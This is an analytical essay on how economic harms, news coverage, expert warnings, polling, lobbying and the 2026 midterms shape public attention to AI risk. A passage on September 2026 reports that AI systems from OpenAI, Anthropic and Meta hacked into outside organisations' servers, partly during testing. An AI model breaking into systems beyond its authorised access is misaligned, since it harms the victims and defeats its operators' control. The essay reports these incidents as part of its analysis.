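Call centers offer better evidence than most industries, because chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline.

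Revelio Labs also compared call centers with other office work in the same middle-income countries, which gives stronger evidence than the timing alone. The two grew together until ChatGPT came out. After that, call centers stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A weak economy should have hurt both, so AI is a likely cause, although companies could also have cut call centers for other reasons.

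Call center jobs have long been a way into formal office work in poorer countries, especially for women and young people. Workers who leave these jobs now rarely move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. A 27-year-old in Manila who supports her parents on a call center salary may therefore lose income even if she is never out of work.

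The Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing in August, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026), although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone". Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that Philippine call center employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million.

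One explanation is that AI makes workers abroad more useful to foreign companies. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. An earlier AI translation tool on eBay raised exports by 17.5%. The Philippines could therefore be gaining work that richer countries are losing, even while the world total falls. But most of the period from 2016 to 2025 came before ChatGPT, so the overall growth may hide a recent slowdown. Filipinos' fear of losing their jobs, the highest in Gallup International's survey, is so far mostly about future losses.

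Other workers in the Philippines, India and Kenya make their living from AI by labelling pictures, rating chatbots' answers and removing violent material. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Kenyans had earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. When content moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union that May, their main concerns were pay, working conditions and mental health care.

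A pause in AI development could leave these workers without an income, and so could an AI system that labels its own data. A data worker in Nairobi could reasonably oppose a pause even if she thought advanced AI was dangerous, because she needs the work to pay her rent. There are too few such workers to explain why people in poorer countries are hopeful about AI, but they illustrate how money can affect someone's view of AI risk without taking up her mental capacity or making her discount the future.

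### How a data center reaches the electricity bill

AI systems run in data centers, large buildings full of computers. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses about 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as 80,000 American homes. It can affect household bills in two ways.

A data center can raise household bills through the price of power and, more slowly, through the cost of the grid. Utilities have to buy more electricity, or reserve more power plants for the hottest and coldest days, and if supply is tight the price goes up for all their customers. They also build new lines, substations and sometimes power plants, then ask a state regulator for permission to recover the cost, plus a profit, through their rates. The regulator decides how to split this between households and the data center.

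A new data center doesn't always raise household bills, because it also helps pay for the existing grid. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of F dollars a year and sells Q kilowatt-hours. The fixed cost per kilowatt-hour is F / Q. If a data center adds ΔF to the costs and ΔQ to the sales, the cost per kilowatt-hour becomes (F + ΔF) / (Q + ΔQ), which is higher only if ΔF / ΔQ is greater than F / Q. The table uses invented numbers for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and assumes that every customer pays the same rate.

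| Situation | Fixed costs | Sales (kWh) | Cost per kWh | Household's yearly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $600 million | 10 billion | 6.0 cents | $600 |
| Data center needs few new lines | $660 million | 12 billion | 5.5 cents | $550 |
| Data center needs many new lines | $840 million | 12 billion | 7.0 cents | $700 |
| Many new lines, but the data center closes | $840 million | 10 billion | 8.4 cents | $840 |

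The last row is the worst for households, because they still have to pay for lines that nobody needs. Regulators can prevent this by making the data center's owner commit to many years of payments, whether or not it uses the power. If they don't, poor households lose the most relative to their income. An extra $240 is more than 1% of an income of $20,000, but about 0.2% of an income of $100,000.

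Studies have found both effects. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that American states where electricity use had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. The main causes of higher prices were spending on grid equipment, damage from storms and wildfires, and the cost of natural gas. But their data ended in 2024, before much of the current building boom.

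The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., reached a very different result for one part of the bill. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years. The monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one auction, or 63% of its $14.7 billion total. These payments are only a small part of what households pay, so the 63% figure can't be applied to the increase in household bills. Data centers' share of price increases therefore varies a great deal from place to place, and a single national figure would be of little use to a family in Ohio or Virginia.

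A household bill shows only the total, so families can't work out how much of it comes from data centers. They can see the buildings, though, and a Quinnipiac University poll found that 72% of Americans opposed having one in their community. Saad reports that in October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data center construction was extremely important to their vote. That is nearly two thirds of the share who said the same about Iran.

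Not all of this opposition is about AI, since people also oppose prisons and landfills near their homes. Some opponents care about noise, farmland or water. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans' concern about AI's environmental effects has grown over the past year. Gallup's respondents didn't have to choose between issues, so the 30% shouldn't be compared with the 4% of voters who put AI among their top two issues. Still, data centers have given many people a reason to attend a public meeting about AI, which the debate about extinction has rarely done.

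### Cheap phones

AI also raises prices in places where few people have heard of data centers. Phones and the computers that run AI both need memory chips, so as chipmakers sell more of their memory to AI companies, less is left for phones. The market research firm IDC forecast in December 2026 that sales of phones priced under $200 would fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*.

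If a $190 phone goes up to $210, it leaves the category, although shops still sell it. Some buyers will pay more, and others will keep an old phone longer or buy a used one, so a drop of 353 million, or about two thirds, does not mean that 353 million people will go without a phone.

But for the poorest buyers, even a small increase matters. If the price of a phone rises from $150 to $210, the increase is more than two weeks' income for someone who earns $100 a month. Many people in low-income countries still have no mobile phone, and high prices will keep some of them offline for longer, which will make them less likely to hear about AI and its dangers. A farmer in Malawi who can't afford her first smartphone because of AI will still say "prices" when an interviewer asks about her country's biggest problem.

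### From 29th place

AI seems to have become a higher priority for Americans because of its economic effects, though it started very low. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm led by the Democratic strategist David Shor, found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that its importance had nevertheless grown more than any other issue's over the previous year, and it had passed guns, climate change and abortion. AI also came ahead of abortion and gun rights in Puck's July poll.

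Most of the concerns Blue Rose found were about money. Nearly four in five people worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and a similar share worried that young people would find fewer jobs. When the firm asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI or give technology companies incentives to innovate, nearly 60% chose helping workers. But the question wasn't neutral, because the second option mentioned companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US". The ranking is stronger evidence, but it can't show that fear for jobs caused AI's rise, because AI was also in the news for many other reasons that year.

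People who distrust those in charge also seem more likely to expect job losses. According to CBS News (2026), two thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, and they were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Large majorities thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and replace workers.

### From jobs to catastrophe?

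Economic anger could make people more interested in catastrophic AI risk, or they could be satisfied by measures that do nothing to reduce that risk. The argument for the first is that the two fears share some premises. An accountant who watches AI take over her colleague's work sees how capable the technology is, which many people doubt when they hear about extinction. If she also concludes that the companies don't care what happens to her, she may more readily believe that they would risk everyone's lives. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

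But losing a job to AI doesn't suggest that AI might escape human control. If anything, it shows a machine doing what its owner wants. The accountant would still need to hear why more capable systems might not do what their owners want.

In *Forget AI ending humanity*, a TechRadar opinion piece, Lance Ulanoff worries that talk of AI causing extinction may be making people ignore its effect on jobs. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give little support to that idea, and polls give little support to the reverse, that concern about jobs reduces concern about extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, most Americans were concerned about human survival, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

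None of this shows that one concern leads to the other. Published totals don't show how many people have both. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 45% were at least somewhat concerned that it would end the human race, so anywhere from 9% to 45% could have given both answers. To test whether one concern leads to the other, researchers could follow people who lose work to AI and ask them a year later what they have read about the technology and which laws they want.

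Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction, so campaigners have a good reason to start with jobs. The risk is that people will agree with the message but not become concerned about anything beyond jobs. Someone who wants compensation for laid-off workers will be satisfied when Congress pays it, although this would do nothing to make advanced AI safer.

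Groups that oppose AI companies have different reasons and want different things. A union may want advance notice of automation, retraining and a share of the profits. Neighbours of a planned data center may want lower bills and a quiet street, and they would get both if the company built it in the next state. Safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute want governments to limit the most advanced systems wherever the computers are.

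These groups can still agree on slowing down. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned about both mass unemployment and loss of control over AI, called in December 2025 for a halt to new data centers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But slowing down would also hurt some workers financially. An electrician wiring a data center may well earn more than she ever has, and construction unions have often supported projects that neighbors want to stop.

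## How do news coverage and expert warnings change public attention?

Expert warnings can bring AI risk to the attention of millions of people within days, but there is little sign so far that they make it a high priority for the public. The most prominent warnings came in September 2026, when researchers at leading AI companies said publicly that AI could kill everyone. In an AP-NORC poll that October, far fewer Americans said AI was important to their vote than said the same of the economy or living costs.

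### What the news can do

Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which problems people think are important. In the classic study of it, published in 1972, the journalism researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the issues that concerned these voters with the space and time that newspapers, magazines and television gave each issue. The two matched almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.95.

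A correlation can't show whether the news led public concern or followed it. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested this in experiments published in 1982. For several days, people in New Haven watched evening news programmes that the researchers had secretly edited. Those who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem.

News should matter most for dangers that people can't observe themselves, such as losing control of AI. Agenda-setting theory therefore predicts that AI will become a higher priority when it gets more coverage, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes, and that it will rank low as long as prices and the Iran war get much more coverage.

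McCombs and Shaw studied a town where most people followed the same few newspapers and television networks. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans' top sources on AI included social media and science communicators as well as the traditional news media. Social media show different stories to different people, so one person can see a warning repeatedly in a week while her neighbour never sees it.

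### How attention fades

Anthony Downs, the economist who developed the theory of rational ignorance, argued in 1972 that public attention to many problems rises and falls in five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. The examples in the table show only one possible way to apply the cycle to AI.

| Stage | What happens | Possible example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the problem is widely known | Experts are alarmed, but the public isn't | Debates about superintelligence before ChatGPT |
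| Alarmed discovery | Dramatic events alarm the public, who expect a quick solution | The warnings of spring 2023 |
| Realising the cost | People learn that a solution would require sacrifices | Fear of falling behind China, or of slower medical progress |
| Gradual decline | People become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over | Lower concern in some polls in 2025 |
| After the peak | The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals | – |

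Downs thought public attention would rise and then fade for problems that harm only a minority at a time, result from arrangements that benefit many other people, and aren't exciting enough to hold the public's interest. AI meets the first two conditions for now, since few people have lost work to it and more than a billion use it. It fits the third less well, because companies release new systems every few months and each release makes the news.

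Downs's cycle is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Because it allows for revivals, the attention in September 2026 could be a late revival of the alarm of 2023 or the start of a much larger one. His theory does make one testable prediction, that support for slowing AI will fall as people learn what they would have to give up.

### Attention since ChatGPT

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% in August 2023, according to Pew Research Center. It was 52% again in June 2026. The public warnings of early 2023, including the May statement on extinction risk, came during this rise. But the warnings may not have caused the rise, because millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time.

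Comparable long-term data on opinions about AI is rare, according to the research website Our World in Data. The table shows questions that pollsters have repeated, including several from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and one that Bentley University and Gallup (2026) ask each year. Figures are percentages of Americans, and a dash means no figure is given.

| Question | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, before September |
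|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 40 | 31 | 39 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | 44 | 55 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | – | 56 | 70 |
| I am concerned that AI may make my job obsolete (Quinnipiac, employed people) | 24 | 21 | 30 |
| I am concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46 | – | 45 |

Two of these series fell between 2023 and 2025 and then recovered, which looks like Downs' gradual decline followed by a revival. Other surveys don't show the dip. YouGov reported in 2025 that Americans were increasingly likely to expect AI to have negative effects on society. In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*.

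Quinnipiac's results suggest that people became more negative about AI without feeling better informed. The share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4, so much of the change may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

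Searches and news stories are more direct measures of attention, but both are easy to misread. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the warnings of 2023. But Google's public search data show each term only relative to the highest point on the chart, so one large spike can make every other month look close to zero. The data don't show how many people searched.

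More news stories about AI don't necessarily mean that people are reading more about its dangers. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles about AI in British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about the industry's products, announcements and research. If coverage since ChatGPT has a similar mix, most of the extra stories could be about new chatbots and share prices. To test whether coverage makes catastrophic AI risk a higher priority for the public, researchers would need to count stories about that risk separately and compare the total with the number of stories about inflation or war.

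### September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 followed several incidents with AI systems that summer. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI said its AI had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.

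On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI, announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views on X by then. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon, according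 to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down.

Earlier warnings had reached far fewer people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his post warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million views in 48 hours.

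These numbers exaggerate how many people Coxon reached. Lichtenberg writes of "over 100 million accounts", but X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views. Many viewers also live outside the United States, and some will have scrolled past without reading. But a tenth of that number would still be a huge audience for an argument about controlling superintelligence.

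### Why this warning?

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had already turned against the AI industry. Opposition to data centers became a majority view in February and March 2026, so by September many people were ready to believe the worst about AI companies. But this can't be the whole explanation. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter attracted much less attention, even though the public was already angry and the signatories could cite a recent hacking incident.

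Coxon's story may have been easier to tell than theirs. In an interview on the public television station TPT's website, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said Coxon had worked at two of the top AI companies and no longer had a stake in either. Coxon had also given up a job, which makes a warning more believable than signing one's name does. Ramkumar thought the hacking incidents and the support from Coxon's colleagues added to the effect.

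Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, a concept that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A post that a few popular accounts happen to share in its first hour can spread widely while an almost identical one gets little attention. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right.

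Outsiders also heard the warning differently from researchers. Axios notes that researchers may use a figure like 10% to mean that they are very uncertain, whereas most people would refuse to board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Geoffrey Hinton had given similar odds for years, but many people learned only in September that staff at AI companies routinely discuss such numbers.

### What the polls found

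Several pollsters asked about AI in the next three weeks. Politico's poll was the quickest, surveying 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Of those polled, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. About half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

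CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. Later the same month, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival.

None of these figures shows that the warnings increased concern. The Argument's poll found in May and June that 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely. Politico's 63% is not evidence of a rise, because "likely" is a much stronger word than "moderate risk". A drop between two differently worded polls is also not evidence that a month of talk about extinction made Americans more relaxed about the pace of AI. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast, while in October, 64% told AP-NORC the same, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports.

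Quinnipiac provides the best comparison, because it used the same words in March and September.

| AI in my daily life will do | April 2025 (%) | March 2026 (%) | September 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44 | 55 | 53 |
| More good than harm | 38 | 34 | 34 |
| No opinion | 18 | 11 | 13 |

Chance alone could easily produce a two-point change. The large shift came before March, when Coxon was still at Anthropic. But the question is about daily life, so it is weak evidence about catastrophic AI risk. Someone newly afraid of extinction might still expect AI to be useful to her next week. To measure the effect of the warnings on that fear, a pollster would have to repeat a question about extinction that was asked before September.

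It is harder to tell whether AI became a higher priority. Gallup's September survey began a week before Coxon's post, so it can't show the full effect of the warnings. AP-NORC's October poll came later, but a single poll can't show whether more people considered AI important to their vote than before.

Agenda setting could still be correct even if AI's priority did not rise. A post on X isn't the same as weeks of front-page coverage, and the war and rising prices were in the news throughout. AI could also rise from 20th to tenth among people's concerns without appearing in Gallup's results. Repeating a top-two question like Echelon Insights' after September would be a more sensitive test.

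### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing human extinction has risen among American liberals but not among conservatives.

| Group | 2023 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42 | 61 |
| Conservatives | 45 | 44 |

If about a quarter of adults are liberals, a 19-point rise among them should raise the national figure by nearly 5 points. Yet YouGov's national figure was 45% in April 2026, about the same as in 2023. Either much of the rise among liberals came after April, perhaps because of the September warnings, or concern fell among people who are neither liberal nor conservative.

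One possible cause is political cues, the signals people take from leaders they trust when they don't have time to study a subject themselves. The political scientist John Zaller argued that the whole public tends to follow party leaders when they agree, and to divide along party lines when they don't. At first, the reaction in September was bipartisan. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence. But President Trump dismissed the warnings, and so did the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

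Trump's dismissal would explain falling concern among conservatives better than it explains rising concern among liberals. Perhaps liberals were reacting against a technology they associate with Trump and with billionaires, or perhaps conservatives' concern would also have risen if he had not dismissed the issue. AP-NORC found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, so political leaders' views may also have fairly little influence on public concern about it.

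The size of the political divide varies across other surveys. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. A week later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Yet Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI in October 2025. That study combined concern about many harms, including job loss and scams, so liberals and conservatives may differ mainly about extinction. Alternatively, their views may have diverged since then.

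A party divide over AI could raise or lower public attention. Candidates who disagree about AI have a reason to talk about it, which gives voters a reason to consider it when they vote. But a conservative who comes to see extinction from AI as a liberal worry may stop listening to even good arguments about it.

### Choosing a message

Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for talking about concrete harms instead of extinction. They argue that people judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, and pay more attention to anything they can relate to their own lives. They conclude that campaigners should talk first about jobs and children, and use the resulting pressure on politicians to win rules that also reduce catastrophic AI risk.

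Their main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set, so they saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less dismissive of extinction and ranked it fourth.

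This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether any of them works. Suppose 2% of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 4% would sign after reading about extinction and 6% after reading about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it doubled the number of signatures. If neither message persuaded anyone to sign, people could still find the jobs message more compelling, and the ranking would be the same.

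Three messages are also a small sample of what someone might say about a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. A better writer, or a speaker with Coxon's history, might improve the result for extinction.

The same researchers' focus groups raise doubts about jobs as a campaign theme. Participants cared a great deal about their work, but they rarely connected the risk of losing it with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message can therefore be compelling without leading people to demand anything from the government.

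Experiments that show different texts to randomly chosen groups measure persuasion better, and the effects so far are small. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study raised belief in existential harm only slightly, and in YouGov's 2023 experiment, hearing about technology leaders' fears made no clear difference to support for a pause. These experiments measured opinions immediately after people read the text, so they can't show whether any effect lasted.

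A direct comparison of messages about extinction, jobs and children would need almost 1,900 people for each message to have an 80% chance of telling a 6% signature rate from a 4% one. Researchers should also contact everyone again a month later, because a message that people quickly forget is of little use to a campaign.

### An evening at Harvard

An hour of discussion might change more minds than a headline. In March 2026, Harvard hosted an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and answered audience questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees before and after the event, and matched both sets of answers for 89 people. The table shows their before-and-after estimates of the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct or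 permanently disempower it.

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate (%) | Lowered estimate (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

The median estimate rose from around 50% to around 70%, which overstates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few answers could move the median into the next range. The average rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The fall among experts came from two people.

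The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimates falls from 33% to 22%. Some attendees may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous.

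Even so, the results for newcomers suggest that unfamiliarity with the argument is an obstacle for some people. A similar event with a randomly invited audience would show whether this is true of the wider public. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again, so it is also unclear whether the newcomers were still thinking about AI a week later.

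## What happens when most people leave AI risk to others?

When most people leave AI risk to others, companies and small organised groups have the most influence over AI rules. Companies don't always win, partly because they disagree with each other. But the people who follow catastrophic AI risk closely are, on average, richer and better educated than the people it could affect.

Leaving a danger to others is often sensible. Airline passengers, for example, trust a regulator to inspect the plane. In the United States, no regulator yet has similar powers over advanced AI, which leaves open who will decide what those powers should be.

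### Quiet politics

The political scientist Culpepper (2010) argued in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that business has more influence over the rules on an issue when the public cares less about it. He called this quiet politics, and his main example was the law on company takeovers in Europe and Japan. Few voters follow takeover law, so politicians gain little by fighting over it and tend to defer to managers, who know the subject. Culpepper attributed managers' influence to this deference and to their lobbying capacity, not to campaign donations.

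Business groups have less political influence when the public is paying attention, but they can still win. In Switzerland, united business groups lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, as Culpepper reports in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021). Yet they helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms.

AI safety rules are well suited to quiet politics because the details are technical. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. It also found that 74% thought it very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. But hardly any of these people will have a view on which systems the standards should cover, or who counts as independent. A law could satisfy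 most of them and still let each company choose and pay its own inspector.

In early December 2026, every federal bill to regulate the most advanced AI was still a proposal. This fits Culpepper's theory but doesn't prove it, because Congress is also slow to act on many popular ideas that no industry opposes.

### A few people who care a lot

Small groups of voters can also win when they care more about an issue than the majority does. Hill argues in *Frustrated Majorities* that candidates sometimes side with such a minority because they can be surer of winning its votes.

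Suppose a candidate supports safety standards and voters are divided as in Quinnipiac's poll, so that of every 100 voters, 86 agree with her and 9 disagree. If 2% of those who agree switch their vote to her because of it, she gains about 1.7 votes. She would lose as many only if 19% of those who disagree switched away from her. For her losses to equal her gains, opponents would have to be about 9.6 times (86 / 9) as likely as supporters to change their vote over the issue.

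There is little sign that ordinary voters who oppose safety standards feel that strongly about them, so Hill's theory can't easily explain why Congress hasn't passed any. The theory may even predict stricter rules, if the voters who care most about AI are those who fear it.

Philip Converse, who studied unstable survey answers, also noticed that some people have firm opinions on the one subject they care about. He called these groups issue publics, and later research found that they exist but are smaller than many political scientists assumed. The neighbours of a planned data center are an example. They know when the council meets, and a councillor who ignores them may lose her seat.

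Voters who care about catastrophic AI risk can't easily tell which candidates agree with them. In Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. That was the highest share for any of the survey's 12 subjects, compared with 33% for the budget deficit.

Making AI a more political issue may not mobilise people either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries that tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects. The messages changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take political action. The result may not apply to messages about catastrophe, but it gives politicians a reason to hesitate before making AI more political.

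### What the money buys

AI companies have spent heavily on lobbying. Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying between January and March (Issue One, 2026, *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations*). Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter, a record for the two (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). These totals cover lobbying on all issues, which for Meta include much more than AI safety.

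Companies and their leaders gave far more to election campaigns. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports over $180 million in gifts from AI developers and a few rich individuals to political groups with ties to the industry. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, had spent $72.3 million by 6 November.

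Of the $72.3 million, groups that wanted stricter rules or attacked the industry's political influence spent $44.4 million, and groups that wanted lighter rules spent $27.9 million. The largest network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, received money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, which favours binding safety rules.

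Culpepper's theory works best when business is united, but the AI industry is divided. A split gives legislators a choice of experts, since one company's engineers can contradict another's. However, both sides belong to the same small industry, and ordinary voters would have trouble raising $40 million to join the argument.

Some of the money goes into making public support look larger. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, reports that a group called Build American AI boasted of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them. That is about a dollar per supporter, and someone who fills in a form after seeing an advertisement may never think about AI policy again.

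### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates from both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

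Polls about the election give very different figures for how much AI mattered to voters, largely because pollsters asked different questions. Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican polling firm, said AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In an October NBC poll, 3% considered AI data centers the country's most important issue, but in NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

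Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites the exit poll as evidence that the issue mattered a great deal, but it also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Perhaps candidates from both parties had turned against data centers, so voters saw little difference between them on the issue.

The local ballot measures are better evidence of what a majority can do about an issue that isn't its priority. Voters in 41 places decided questions about data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 times. They approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. Voters don't have to weigh AI against inflation on a ballot measure, so people who have never chosen a candidate because of a data center can still vote against building one.

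The super PACs' results are harder to learn from, because party explains nearly all of them. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that it entered. The Democrats whom Public First backed won and most of its Republicans lost, although both had promised much the same on AI safety. All ten candidates whom two other groups targeted also lost, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats did very well.

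Politicians may act on these results anyway. As Culpepper points out, voters can influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money, and suspects that in early 2027 they will pass a bill requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Such a bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

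The details of an AI law will probably get much less attention than the vote on it. Lobbying by AI companies rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, when regulation began to look likely, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Mills reports that voters in Buchanan's poll wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, much as they did on health insurers and drug companies. A voter who wants a crackdown can easily find out whether Congress passed a law, but she is unlikely to read the exemptions.

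### Strong rules without much public pressure

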